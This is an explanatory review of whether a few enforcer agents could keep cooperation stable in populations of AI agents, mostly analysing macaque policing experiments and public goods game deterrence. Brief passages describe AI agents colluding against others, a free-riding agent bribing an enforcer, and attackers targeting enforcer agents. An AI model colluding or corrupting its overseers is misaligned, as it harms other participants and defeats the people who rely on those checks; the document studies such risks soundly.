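# Can policing by a few agents stabilize cooperation in populations of AI systems?

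## What policing is and what problem it is meant to solve

In the study of social groups, policing is action by a third party that stops or penalizes conflict or cheating among others. Human police forces do this, but biologists also use the word for honeybee workers that eat other workers' eggs and for monkeys that break up fights. Economists study a similar arrangement called centralized punishment, and computer scientists now build similar arrangements into groups of AI programs. These researchers are all interested in robustness, which is a group's capacity to keep functioning when its members fight, cheat, fail or leave.

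Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005), in *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, observed a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques. Three adult males and the top-ranking female did most of the effective peacekeeping, and when the experimenters removed the three males, aggression rose and friendly contact fell. This raises the question of whether a few AI agents could keep the peace in a large population of AI systems, but the comparison needs care because a policing monkey and a policing AI agent often do quite different jobs.

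### Kinds of intervention and punishment

An enforcer is any individual, person, agent or host that does the policing. A host runs the platform on which agents meet. Some enforcers deal with fights. Impartial intervention means breaking up a fight without taking a side. Flack, de Waal and Krakauer (2005), in *Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species*, counted three behaviours as impartial: standing between the opponents, attacking or threatening both at once, and approaching the fight. Partial intervention means entering a fight to support one side. Over 156 hours, the 48 adults and subadults in the macaque group they studied made 1,135 partial interventions and 447 impartial ones.

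Only impartial intervention counted as policing in that study. Beisner and McCowan (2013) argue in *Policing in Nonhuman Primates* that this is too strict, because some side-taking in rhesus macaques also controls conflict for the group's benefit, for instance when the intervener supports an animal that is not a relative. They have a point, since a police officer who restrains an attacker takes a side but is still policing. Still, in the primate literature "policing" mostly means impartial intervention.

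Peer punishment and centralized sanctioning are other ways to deal with cheating. Under peer punishment, any member may sanction any other, usually at some loss to the punisher. Under centralized sanctioning, only one or a few designated members can punish. A group of five in which everyone can fine everyone else has peer punishment, and it would have centralized sanctioning if four of them lost that power.

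Forms of policing also differ in when they act. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) distinguishes deterrence, which discourages an act by penalizing it afterwards, from prevention, which makes the act impossible. Prevention suits software because code can block an action. Breaking up a fight fits neither category well, because the fight has already begun and the enforcer may end it without penalizing anyone.

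### The public goods game

The standard model of cheating is the public goods game, in which each player gains by keeping resources although all are better off if everyone contributes. Every player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, who have AI agents play the game, write a player's payoff in this way:

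payoff = e − c + ρC

Here e is the endowment, c is the player's own contribution, and C is the sum of all contributions. The marginal per-capita return, ρ (rho), is what each player gets back for every point that anyone contributes. The game poses a dilemma when ρ is below 1 but above 1 divided by the number of players, because each contributed point returns less than a point to the contributor but more than a point to the group.

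Take five players with 10 points each and ρ = 0.5, and let each player contribute everything or nothing.

| Free riders | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | – | 125 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 110 |
| 2 | 15 | 25 | 95 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 65 |
| 5 | – | 10 | 50 |

If all five players contribute, each ends with 25 points. If nobody does, each keeps the original 10. A free rider is a member who takes the benefits of others' contributions and contributes little or nothing. A single free rider gets 30 points, while the four contributors get 20 each. Free riding earns a player 5 points more than contributing, whatever the others do. The player gets 30 instead of 25 when all the others contribute, and 10 instead of 5 when none do. If all five players follow this reasoning, each ends with 10 points instead of the 25 they could have had.

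People are not quite this selfish, at least at first. *Sustaining cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kamijo, Nihonsugi and colleagues, 2011) summarizes laboratory experiments showing that contributions in repeated games often begin at 40 to 60 percent of the endowment, then fall steadily towards zero.

### When a fine deters

An enforcer can change these payoffs with a fine. A player who withholds c points keeps all of them but loses ρc from the shared return, so the gain from withholding is (1 − ρ)c. With 10 points and ρ = 0.5, that is 5. Against this stands the expected loss, the chance q of being sanctioned times the fine F. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives a simple case: a fine of $1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction amounts to an expected punishment of $100. Kamijo and colleagues carry this reasoning, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, over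 to the public goods game. A player who cares only about points will contribute if

qF > (1 − ρ)c

which in the worked example means qF > 5.

If the enforcer catches every free rider, any fine above 5 points is enough to deter free riding. If it catches half of them, the fine must exceed 10, and if it catches one in ten, the fine must exceed 50. But a lone free rider ends the round with only 30 points, and Baltaji and Varshney cap each fine at what the player has. If that is 30 points, the chance of a sanction must be above one in six, however high the nominal fine is.

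The size of the fine also limits how large a contribution can be enforced. Suppose the enforcer always catches violators but can take only 4 points from each. In Kamijo and colleagues' analysis, players will then meet a required contribution of 7, because withholding 7 points gains them only 3.5. They won't meet a required contribution of 10, because withholding 10 points gains them 5, which is more than the fine. Their best response is to contribute nothing, since the fine is the same however much they withhold.

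Mistakes also weaken deterrence. Stigler points out that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because innocent people then risk punishment too. Suppose an enforcer fines free riders 10 points with a chance of 60 percent, for an expected loss of 6. If the enforcer also wrongly fines contributors 20 percent of the time, they have an expected loss of 2. The fines now make free riding only 4 points worse than contributing, so free riding is again the better choice. Enforcers can also weaken deterrence by being absent or overloaded, which lowers the chance of punishment (q) for everybody, by taking bribes, which lowers it for whoever pays, or by dishonestly fining the innocent.

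An enforcer that can't punish every offender could still keep a whole group cooperating, provided it always finds the worst one. Kamijo and colleagues analyse a rule that fines only the lowest contributor below the required level, which they compare to a traffic officer who sees several speeding cars and stops only the fastest. With a fine of 6 and a required contribution of 10, full contribution is still the only equilibrium (a state in which no player gains by changing course alone). The first player to stop contributing would gain 5 but lose 6 to the fine as the lowest contributor. However, the rule fines everyone who ties for lowest, so a group that starts out full of free riders would still exceed the enforcer's capacity.

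*Deterrence or Punishment?* (2026) reports an experiment which suggests that the formula only partly describes real behaviour. It compared three schemes with the same expected fine, q times F: a low chance of a high fine, a medium chance of a medium fine, and a high chance of a low fine. All three raised cooperation, but the middle scheme raised it most. Players who looked only at the expected fine would have had no reason to cooperate more under one scheme than another. There is more reason to doubt that the formula describes AI agents. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that agents built on language models do not fear punishment, may not remember it, and act from a prompt and a profile rather than from interests of their own. Unlike prevention, deterrence requires an agent that notices the expected loss and changes its behaviour because of it.

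### Who does the punishing

So far, punishing has taken nothing from the enforcer, but real punishment takes effort and can provoke revenge. Suppose that in the five-player game a contributor can spend 2 points to take 6 from the lone free rider. That contributor ends the round with 18 points, while the other three have 20. If the free rider contributes from then on, all four go from 20 to 25 points a round, including the three who didn't punish, so each contributor does best to wait for someone else to do it.

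Punishment is itself a public good, as *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* explains, so members can contribute to the pool and still free ride on those who punish. This is the second-order free-rider problem. Members could punish the non-punishers, but someone would have to give up resources to do that too. Botta, Blanco and Schaerer (2024), in *Discipline and punishment in panoptical public goods games*, describe the danger of an infinite regress and add that people seem reluctant to punish non-punishers anyway.

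*Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) reviews other weaknesses of peer punishment. It fails when a sanction costs the punisher too much relative to the harm it does to the target. Free riders sometimes punish contributors, out of spite or in retaliation. Heavy punishment can keep contributions up while reducing the earnings that contributions were supposed to bring.

One answer is to leave punishment to a few members, since a group often needs only one punisher. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* reports that when members of laboratory groups faced different costs of punishing, they tacitly left the task to the strongest member. In the experiment by Gross and colleagues, contributors who preferred not to punish gave their power to punish to others who were willing. A designated enforcer can also be safe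 from retaliation, as police officers largely are. Kamijo and colleagues cite evidence that contributors punish less when their targets can retaliate.

Someone still has to pay the enforcer. Botta and colleagues cite a mathematical result by Sigmund and co-workers that a central punishment fund is more stable than peer punishment only if it also punishes members who refuse to pay into it. An AI population may avoid this part of the problem because the company that runs the platform can pay for enforcement, but the agents then depend on that company's honesty.

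### Stopping fights and punishing free riders

The second-order problem arises among monkeys too. An animal that steps into a fight risks an attack, while the whole group benefits from the peace, so Flack, de Waal and Krakauer consider impartial policing hard to evolve. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) define policing as "physically impartial intervention into conflicts". Their enforcers differed from those in a public goods game because they stopped fights and did not penalize animals that failed to share.

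Breaking up fights and punishing free riders require different abilities. To break up a fight, an enforcer has to notice it and be strong enough that both opponents give way, but it hardly matters who started the fight. To punish free riders, an enforcer has to know who contributed what, because fining the wrong members undoes the deterrent. Breaking up a fight also ends it immediately, while a fine comes after the harm and helps only if it changes what members do later. In the last round of a game, a fine therefore only destroys points.

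Nearly all the animal evidence concerns fights, whereas most experiments with AI agents concern free riders. The macaque evidence can support the general idea that a few members may provide a service everyone else relies on, but it is weak evidence that a few agents with the power to fine will get the others to contribute.

### Populations of AI agents and how they fail

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser or a payment account. A single trained model can run as millions of instances. A population of agents is a set of these programs whose actions affect one another. They may work for one owner or many.

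Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, use the word "society" only for populations with four properties. The agents have their own objectives, are subject to shared rules, make their own decisions, and interact over time in large numbers. A programming team of one planner, one executor and one reviewer does not qualify, because all three serve a single goal. Two or three agents negotiating a price do not qualify either. One simulation reached 10,000 agents, but with cooperative goals and rules that its designers had fixed. Lee and colleagues argue that no existing system fully has all four properties.

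The evidence leaves open whether a few agents can police a large population. Four macaques did most of the effective policing in a group of 84, or one for every 21 members, and the leader in Baltaji and Varshney's game watches only four other players. At the macaque ratio, a population of 10,000 agents would have nearly 500 enforcers. They would need some way to coordinate and might need policing themselves.

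*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. In one of the paper's tests, two models were trained on different countries' rules for letting an emergency vehicle pass, so one moved to the right and the other to the left. They failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Fines from an enforcer would do little here, because neither agent gained anything by blocking the road and what they needed was a common convention.

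Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with different but partly overlapping goals where some other outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. This includes wars and lawsuits, as well as the public goods game when nobody contributes, since all five players would prefer 25 points to 10. It doesn't include the case of one free rider, because any other set of contributions would leave that player with fewer than 30 points. An enforcer who makes the free rider contribute raises the group's total from 110 to 125 points but leaves the free rider with 5 fewer. Most policing of either kind is aimed at conflict in this broad sense.

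Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms others or defeats the rules the agents are under, as when sellers in a market keep prices high together. Designers do not want this kind of cooperation, and an enforcer may be able to detect and penalize it. But an enforcer can also collude. For example, a free rider can bribe the enforcer not to penalize it, which benefits both at the expense of everyone who contributed.

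## What happened when three males were removed from a macaque group

Removing enforcers from a group can show what they contribute. Jessica Flack did this in 1998 with the 84 pigtailed macaques already mentioned, which lived at the Yerkes National Primate Research Center in Georgia. Flack and co-workers published the results in two papers, one in 2005 about fighting and friendly behaviour and one in 2006 about the group's social networks. They call this kind of removal experiment a knockout, after the practice in genetics of disabling a gene to find out what it does.

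Earlier studies had tried something similar with the same species. Sackett, Oswald and Erwin (1975), in *Aggression among captive female pigtail monkeys in all-female and harem groups*, found substantially more aggression among females in all-female groups than in groups with one male. Dazey, Kuyk and Oswald (1977), in *Effects of group composition on agonistic behavior of captive pigtailed macaques*, found the same pattern. Oswald and Erwin (1976), in *Control of intragroup aggression by male pigtail monkeys (Macaca nemestrina)*, described a "control role" that one male in each group usually fills, often intervening in fights by attacking or threatening one of the fighters.

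Flack and colleagues object that the early removal studies lacked adequate controls, measured only aggression, and did not examine what the removed animals normally did for the group. A rise in fighting could be due to the loss of policing, or only to females fighting more when no large male is around.

### How the experiment worked

The group had four adult males, 25 adult females and 19 subadults, which are socially mature but not fully grown. The other 36 animals were too young to count in the analysis. *Control of finite critical behaviour in a small-scale social system*, a later study of the same animals, gives the age cut-off as 48 months for males and 36 months for females. The whole group shared a 125-by-65-foot outdoor compound with attached indoor housing.

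Flack removed the first-, second- and third-ranking males. These three and the alpha (top-ranking) female averaged 34.5 effective interventions each, about six times the average of 5.8 for the other 44 adults and subadults. By these averages, the four made 138 effective interventions and the others about 255, so the four made about a third of the total and the three males perhaps a quarter. Flack and colleagues describe the four as doing the "vast majority" of effective conflict management, but the averages don't support this if both count the same thing.

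The alpha female stayed in the group throughout. Female macaques hold their ranks through alliances with one another, so removing her might have disrupted the whole female hierarchy and made the result harder to interpret. Because she stayed, the experiment reduced policing without ending it.

Once every two weeks, on a randomly chosen day, Flack and an assistant walked into the compound and singled out the males one at a time until each ran through a door into the indoor housing. The males stayed there for 10 hours, where they could see and hear the group but barely touch it. Observation began two hours after the removal, to let the disturbance die down, and lasted eight hours, so the 78 hours of removal data come from about ten days. Another 156 hours come from control days, when nobody interfered with the group, during the same 20 weeks from June to October. Because removal and control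 days alternated through the summer, slow changes in the weather or the group should have affected both about equally. The average temperature was 87.9°F on control days and 89.6°F on removal days.

The analysis then compared each of the 45 remaining adults and subadults with itself across the two conditions. This canceled out lasting differences in temperament, such as one animal being more quarrelsome than another.

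The 1998 removals were brief, so they can show what the males contributed but not how the group would fare without them permanently. Flack, Hammerstein and Krakauer (2011), in *Robustness in Biological and Social Systems*, explain that a researcher who wants to know what a mechanism contributes must disable it only briefly, because otherwise the group may adapt by building a substitute or activating a dormant one. To find out whether the group can survive the loss, the researcher must wait to see whether and how it adapts.

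The 2005 paper sets out four possible outcomes. The group might not change, if the males affected only the fights they entered. Other animals might take over the policing, in which case they would intervene impartially more often and aggression would stay level. The group might become more like rhesus macaques, a related species with more aggression, less friendly contact and more side-taking in fights. Or it might destabilize, with more aggression and less friendly contact but no change in how animals intervene.

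### Fights became worse, but hardly more frequent

The researchers compared 32 measures of behaviour. With so many, one or two would probably pass the usual 5 percent significance threshold by chance even if the removals had no effect, so they set stricter thresholds. They sorted the measures into 12 categories and divided the 5 percent by the number of tests in each category. In a category of three measures, for example, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the removals had no effect) had to be below 0.0167.

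| Average for the remaining animals | Control days | Removal days | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of aggression in two-party fights | 0.13 | 0.17 | No |
| Rate of aggression when intervening | 0.08 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Intensity of aggression when intervening | 3.13 | 3.57 | Yes |
| Intensity of redirected aggression | 2.47 | 3.08 | Yes |
| Rate of joining another's attack | 0.02 | 0.04 | Yes |
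| Share of conflicts followed by reconciliation | 0.25 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Rate of grooming received | 0.06 | 0.05 | Yes |

Redirected aggression is aggression that a fighter turns on a bystander. The rate of joint attacks, in which a second intervener joins a first in attacking one of the fighters, doubled. The share of fights followed by reconciliation, friendly contact that the researchers regard as repairing the relationship, fell by about a third.

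Biting also increased, rising in 26 animals and falling in 16, and the change passed its significance threshold. Flack and colleagues also report a significant fall in play, but their printed counts for play add up to 65 animals, while the analysis covered 45, so it is hard to judge how widespread the fall was. The paper's text also mentions a rise in contact-sitting and sitting within arm's reach, but the two measures together missed their threshold.

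Nearly all the significant changes in aggression were in what happened after a fight had started. The rate of two-party aggression also rose, but its p-value of 0.02 narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance. The overall rate of recorded conflicts rose by less than 3 percent, from 7.1 an hour (1,111 conflicts in 156 control hours) to 7.3 an hour (570 conflicts in 78 removal hours).

A conflict can include several aggressive exchanges, as when two animals fight and a third attacks one of them. The observers counted 2,409 exchanges on control days and 1,324 on removal days. That is 2.17 per conflict with the males present and 2.32 without them, a rise of about 7 percent, so the average fight spread a little further. Together with the extra biting and the joint attacks, this suggests that the males mainly kept fights from spreading and becoming more violent, and had much less effect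 on how often fights broke out.

These totals need caution because nobody has tested them for significance, and the control-day figures may include fights involving the three males, who couldn't fight the others while shut indoors. If the males took part in a fair number of the control-day conflicts, then conflicts among the other 45 rose by more than 3 percent, which would fit the near-significant rise in two-party aggression. A modest increase in frequency is therefore quite possible. Still, Flack and colleagues have weaker evidence that policing prevents conflicts "from occurring in the first place" than that it limits their spread and severity.

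Removing the males probably also changed how the macaques behaved in fights the males would not have stopped. On control days, fewer than 20 percent of fights received an effective intervention from any macaque. Reconciliation fell by 8 percentage points across all conflicts. If only the policed fights had changed, reconciliation in those fights would have had to drop by more than 40 points to produce this decline, which seems unlikely.

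Flack and colleagues suggest that the presence of the policing animals alone changes how others are willing to interact. The experiment can't confirm this because it removed the males' presence and their interventions together. But the other macaques could still see and hear the males indoors, and evidently that was not enough to keep them calm. Perhaps the males had to be able to reach a fight.

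### What changed in the social networks

The 2006 paper also examines whether the males' absence altered who spent time with whom. In scans every 15 minutes, the observer noted which animals were grooming, playing, sitting in contact, or sitting within arm's reach of one another (proximity). Each behaviour gives a network of animals, with a single link between any two seen doing it together, however often they did so. Since longer observation reveals more partners, the researchers randomly drew 235 of the 494 control scans to match the 235 scans from removal days.

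Simply comparing control days with removal days would be misleading. Suppose that a female grooms with 12 others, including two of the males. When the males are shut indoors, she has 10 partners even if she behaves exactly as before. Flack and colleagues therefore compared three conditions:

- the observed network, with every animal present;
- the same network with the three males deleted from the data, which gives the loss of partners that follows from arithmetic alone;
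- the network on days when the males were physically removed.

Only the difference between the network with the males deleted from the data and the network after they were physically removed reflects a change in how the remaining animals behaved.

The simplest property of a network is degree, the number of partners an animal has. The averages were as follows.

| Network | Everyone present | Males deleted from data | Males physically removed | Change between the last two |
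|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming | 11.98 | 10.62 | 9.33 | Significant fall |
| Play | 3.69 | 3.59 | 2.48 | Significant fall |
| Contact-sitting | 16.00 | 14.93 | 14.80 | Not significant |
| Proximity | 26.47 | 24.18 | 24.98 | Not significant |

The average animal had 2.65 fewer grooming partners on removal days than on control days. About half of that drop occurred because the removed males were no longer available as partners, and the other half because the remaining animals changed their behaviour. For play, which the researchers tested in only 29 animals because some never played, nearly all of the drop came from changed behaviour. The animals had almost a third fewer play partners than they would have had if only the males' availability had changed.

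The number of contact-sitting partners hardly changed after the removal, and the number of proximity partners rose slightly, which is evidence against a general withdrawal. Scientific American's *Monkey Police Provide Social Stability* reported that without their police the monkeys formed small groups and sat apart to avoid conflict, but these figures don't support the claim that they sat apart. The monkeys did groom and play with fewer partners. Grooming and play require more trust than sitting nearby, so this pattern would make sense if the monkeys had become warier, though the experiment did not measure wariness directly.

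The 2006 paper defines an animal's reach as the number of animals within two steps of it in the network, which covers its partners and their partners. Reach matters because behaviour can spread along these links. An animal that has been groomed may then groom a third animal, and an animal drawn into a fight may bring its own supporters. In the grooming network, the average animal could reach 90 percent of the others when the males were only deleted from the data, and 79 percent when they were physically removed. In the play network, the corresponding figures were 20 percent and 11 percent.

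Animals with fewer partners reach fewer others, so Flack and colleagues also compared each network with random networks in which every animal kept its number of partners but the links were shuffled. They conclude that reach among the remaining animals was lower on removal days than their numbers of partners would explain, and suggest that the animals pulled back to stop aggression from spreading. The extra loss is small, however, and most of the fall in reach came from having fewer partners. In the shuffled grooming networks, average reach was 93 percent with the males deleted and 83 percent with them removed, and the real network was 3 points lower in the first case and 4 points lower in the second.

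Assortativity is the tendency of animals to associate with others that have a similar number of partners. It is high if well-connected monkeys groom mostly with other well-connected monkeys, and loners with loners. Assortativity in grooming, play and contact-sitting was higher when the males were physically absent than when they were only deleted from the data. Flack and colleagues think this increase may have helped preserve some cooperation while reducing the variety of partners. They give no significance test for the changes in reach or assortativity, so the evidence for both is weaker than the evidence for the fall in grooming and play partners.

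The last property is clustering, the share of pairs among an animal's partners that are also partners of each other. An animal with four partners has six such pairs, and if three of them are linked, its clustering is 0.5. High clustering is a sign of cliques, and Flack and colleagues conclude that policing favours an open society over a cliquish one. On this measure, only the proximity network supports their conclusion. Its clustering rose from 0.61 with the males deleted to 0.64 with them removed, while clustering in the other three networks fell slightly but not significantly. The proximity result also has another problem, discussed below.

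The network evidence best supports the narrow claim that the other macaques groomed and played with fewer partners when the three males were absent. The abstract of the 2006 paper describes smaller and less integrated networks in all four behaviours, which is more than the tests support.

### Was it the loss of policing?

The removals clearly changed the group, but it is harder to show that the loss of policing caused the changes, because the three animals were also the highest-ranking males. Flack and colleagues tried to rule out several other explanations.

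Removing any animal might disturb a group. Flack and colleagues had an unplanned chance to test this when veterinarians permanently removed a sick, very low-ranking female, who had done no effective policing, in the last weeks of the study. Comparing control days before and after she left, they found none of the harmful changes that followed the males' removal. The only significant difference was a drop in the intensity of aggression by interveners, from 3.09 to 2.79.

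This comparison makes it unlikely that losing just any member would have had the same effect, but it shows little else. It involved one female at the bottom of the hierarchy, whereas the main experiment removed three males at the top. Her removal was also permanent and took place late in the season, when the weather was cooler, though the researchers found no effect of the cooler weather when they split the data in half. After she left, clustering in the proximity network rose from 0.55 to 0.58, about as much as it did when the males were removed. The researchers also point out that the sample was small and that the proximity network may be sensitive to the loss of any member. The one significant result on clustering therefore can't safely be attributed to policing.

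A better comparison would have been to remove three equally powerful animals that did not police, but this group had none, because power and policing went together. Some evidence suggests the comparison would matter. In a rhesus group studied in *Matrilineal Behavioral and Physiological Changes following the Removal of a Non-Alpha Matriarch*, aggression rose within a senior female's family after she was removed, although she was not the group's top-ranking female.

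Aggression might also have risen because the remaining animals fought over the vacant top ranks, even if policing had no value. Scientific American quotes Flack's worry about dominance struggles as the reason for keeping the removals short. The researchers looked for two signs of such a struggle. Animals under challenge should fight back more, but the share of aggression that met with aggression in return barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29. Lower-ranking animals should also attack higher-ranking ones more often, but they did so significantly less, with the rate falling in 30 animals and rising in only 4. These results are convincing evidence against a struggle for rank, and they hint that aggression ran more strictly down the hierarchy while the males were away.

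Flack and colleagues think the removals probably disrupted only the policing, and not some other way the males held the group together, such as being favourite companions. The males were among the better-connected animals in three of the four networks, but not exceptionally so, and they did not receive an unusual amount of grooming. They also were not brokers, animals that link otherwise separate circles. In the three networks tested for this, an animal's standing in the group did not correlate with how often it lay on the shortest path between others.

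That is reasonable for friendly contact, but it leaves out intimidation. A large, dominant male could restrain others simply because they fear he will attack if they make trouble near him, whether or not he ever breaks up a fight impartially. The early studies fit this explanation at least as well as they fit policing. A single male was enough to lower aggression among females, and the males that Oswald and Erwin describe stopped fights by attacking one of the fighters. If fear of powerful males reduces aggression, impartiality might matter little. The 1998 experiment could not separate intimidation from policing, and Flack and colleagues note in the 2011 chapter that individuals with several roles are a persistent problem for this method.

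There was also no sham removal, in which the researchers would have walked in, singled out the males and then let them stay. People entered and drove animals indoors only on removal days, so the disturbance could explain some of the difference between removal days and other days. The group was used to animals being taken out for veterinary care, and the two-hour wait should have reduced its effect. The observer could also see whether the males were in the compound, so the scoring of behaviour, such as the intensity of an attack, was not blind.

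These doubts make it less certain that impartial intervention in particular was responsible. They do much less to weaken the simpler conclusion that the group got on worse on days when its three strongest males were locked away. *Evolutionary foundations of cooperation and group cohesion*, a 2011 review of theory, presents the experiment as a case of policing promoting cohesion and does not consider whether the males' rank alone might explain the result.

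### Nobody took over

Flack and colleagues found no significant sign that other animals took over policing after the males were removed. Impartial interventions did not make up a significantly larger share of the remaining animals' interventions. The share of interventions that reduced or ended a fight fell from 0.28 to 0.24, whereas a replacement should have raised it. About half of all interventions were aggressive, both with and without the males.

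Judging by the printed counts, impartial interventions took up a larger share of the total for 20 of the remaining animals, a smaller share for 8 and the same share for 17. The p-value was 0.06, far from the corrected threshold of 0.01, so the paper counts this as no change. But it would also be consistent with other animals trying weakly to fill the gap without the strength to make opponents give way. The alpha female, who did have the standing to do so, was there throughout, but that was not enough to prevent the changes.

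No successor emerged in 10 hours, which is not surprising. An animal can police effectively only if others accept its authority, and in this species that depends on rank signals that change slowly. The removed males also returned the same evening every time. Flack and colleagues leave open whether a permanent loss would produce new enforcers, make the group more like a rhesus society or split it in two.

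### One group and ten days

The significance tests treat the 45 animals as separate cases, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. The animals all lived in the same compound and fought and groomed with one another, so one fight that got out of hand on a removal day could raise several animals' scores at once. The independent evidence comes from one group, one set of three males and about ten days of removal.

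Studying more groups would help a good deal. *Social manipulations trigger shifts in group-level dominance patterns* describes one way to do this, in which researchers removed parakeets of different ranks from four captive groups and later returned them. Doing this with large groups of macaques would be expensive, and for pigtailed macaques the older studies are the closest thing to a replication. There, too, aggression was lower when a powerful male was present. Flack and colleagues add that removing mid-ranking males made no difference in those studies. But the older studies did not measure reconciliation, grooming or networks, so the only evidence on these comes from the 1998 group.

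Captivity may matter too, because macaques in a compound can't leave after a fight, as they might in a forest. There are no detailed data on how wild pigtailed macaques intervene. *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks*, a study of rhesus macaques, cautions that policing may stabilize only societies in which power is as unequally distributed as it was here.

### The danger of relying on a few

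If the three males did keep the peace for everyone, the group was vulnerable to losing them. Flack and colleagues argue that when a few individuals perform a function on which all the others depend, losing those few affects the entire system. They compare the macaques to networks such as the internet, where a few hubs have very many connections. Such networks usually survive the failure of random nodes, because most nodes are unimportant, but break apart when someone attacks the hubs.

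If illness struck three of the group's 48 mature animals at random, there would be an 82 percent chance that it spared all three policing males, and only about one chance in 17,000 that it struck all of them. Someone who targeted the strongest males could remove all three in a morning, as Flack did. A population of AI agents with a handful of enforcers would likewise be more vulnerable to deliberate attack than to random failure, since an attacker has good reason to target the enforcers first.

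Spare enforcers would reduce the danger, and so would a way to appoint new ones. Flack and colleagues compare this to duplicate genes. A second copy of a gene protects an organism when the first one fails, but the organism then has no backup. Similarly, a group that loses its police needs a way to recreate the role. The macaques never had to find one because the removed males were always back by nightfall.

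## Why a few individuals can police at low cost

A monkey that steps into a fight risks being attacked by both fighters. The three males and the alpha female in the Yerkes group intervened often, but others seldom attacked them for it. In their 2005 study of policing cost, Flack and colleagues attribute this to power, because an animal that everyone expects to win rarely has to fight. Evolutionary models suggest further conditions that make policing worthwhile, though in most of these models anyone may police.

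### Power as agreement within the group

A pigtailed macaque signals submission by silently baring its teeth. In any pair, the same animal nearly always gives the signal, and it usually yields when the two conflict. Flack recorded 1,218 of these displays, counting only those made in peaceful moments, when the sender was looking at the receiver and did not also crouch, flee or scream. The signals therefore measure what the monkeys expect of one another, separately from the outcome of any particular fight.

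An animal's power score combines the number of signals it receives with how evenly they come from different senders:

power = R × H, where H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here R is the total number of signals received and pⱼ is the share that comes from sender j. Suppose three monkeys each receive 40 signals. The first gets them all from one sender, so H and its score are both zero. The second gets 20 from each of two senders. The third gets 5 from each of eight senders and scores three times as high as the second. A high score thus requires a consensus that the animal can use force successfully. This consensus matters because macaque fights often involve several animals, and an enforcer has to impress all of them.

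Power was very unequal. The average power score was 81, but the alpha male scored 1,101, more than a quarter of the total for all 48 adults and subadults. The scores followed a lognormal distribution, in which most values are low and close together and a few are much higher.

### How often intervention worked and what it cost

Of the 447 impartial interventions, 189 (42 percent) succeeded. Flack counted an intervention as successful if, within five seconds, the fight stopped for at least two minutes or dropped to a lower level of aggression for the rest of the fight. The opponents also had to be watching the intervener, interacting with it or withdrawing. Half of all conflicts lasted 15 seconds or less, so some of these fights would have ended anyway, and 42 percent probably overstates the effect.

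The three males and the alpha female had 138 of the 189 successes, or 73 percent, so they did most of the effective policing. The printed average of 5.8 for the other 44 animals must measure something other than successes, because the remaining 51 successes come to only about 1.2 per animal.

One animal, presumably the alpha male, had 85 successes. No animal made more than 102 attempts, so this one succeeded at least 83 percent of the time. The other animals combined succeeded in less than a third of their attempts.

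| | Impartial interventions | Partial interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 447 | 1,135 |
| Aggressive responses | 37 | 164 |
| Responses per 100 interventions | 8 | 14 |
| Average of the animals' own rates | 15% | 15% |

The average animal met aggression equally often whether it intervened impartially or took sides. Impartial interventions look safer when all interventions are pooled because the animals that made most of the impartial ones rarely met retaliation. So impartiality alone probably did not protect an intervener. Only four of the 1,582 interventions of both kinds led to a severe bite that caused injury.

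The powerful animals also needed little force. They could intervene just by walking to within three to five metres of a fight, and Flack and colleagues describe the most effective interventions as the most low-key. On this account, policing takes little force partly because other animals fear the powerful ones, which helps explain why the removal experiment could not separate policing from intimidation.

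The four monkeys were probably not policing to protect their relatives, since 98.5 percent of their policing interventions were in fights between animals unrelated to them. Across the group, power accounted for 47 percent of the variation in how often animals policed, while family size accounted for at most 10 percent and was not statistically significant.

The relation between power and cost is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. Among the 12 animals with above-average power, power accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the cost of policing and 96 percent of the variation in its effectiveness, but the alpha male's score was so far from the others that he strongly influenced both results. Among the 33 animals below the average, power predicted little. The data therefore show that one or a few exceptional animals policed effectively at low cost, but not that each increase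 in power lowered the cost. The more powerful an intervener was, the less often it made a fight worse, and this finding depends less on the alpha male.

Flack and colleagues also built a simple model to test whether policing requires power to be so unequal within the group. In the model, an individual from the top 1 percent of the power distribution intervenes in every fight. Its chance of success depends on the gap between its power and that of the stronger fighter. In one version the chance is 1 − e^(−gap), so it succeeds 39 percent of the time with a gap of 0.5 and 95 percent with a gap of 3.

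As power becomes more unequal in this model, the total cost of fighting first rises and then falls, so moderate inequality is worst. The model assumes that the top animal intervenes, so it does not explain how policing begins. Its formula also oddly makes the cost of intervening rise with the power gap, whereas in the real group the most powerful animals had the lowest costs.

### When policing pays in Frank's model

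The macaque study leaves open why an enforcer should bother at all, even at low cost, when the whole group enjoys the benefit. The biologist Steven Frank offered an answer in a model in which any member of a group can police. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, introduced the idea to explain how competing units, such as early genes, could have formed cooperative wholes. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives an individual's fitness, or reproductive success, as

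w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

Here a is how much an individual invests in policing and z is how selfishly it competes. A bar over a letter means the group average, and c and d are the costs of policing and competing. The first factor is the strength an individual has left after both costs. The second is its share of the group's resources. Policing ensures that a fraction ā is divided equally, and members compete for the rest. The third is the success of the whole group, which falls as the amount of selfishness not suppressed by policing rises.

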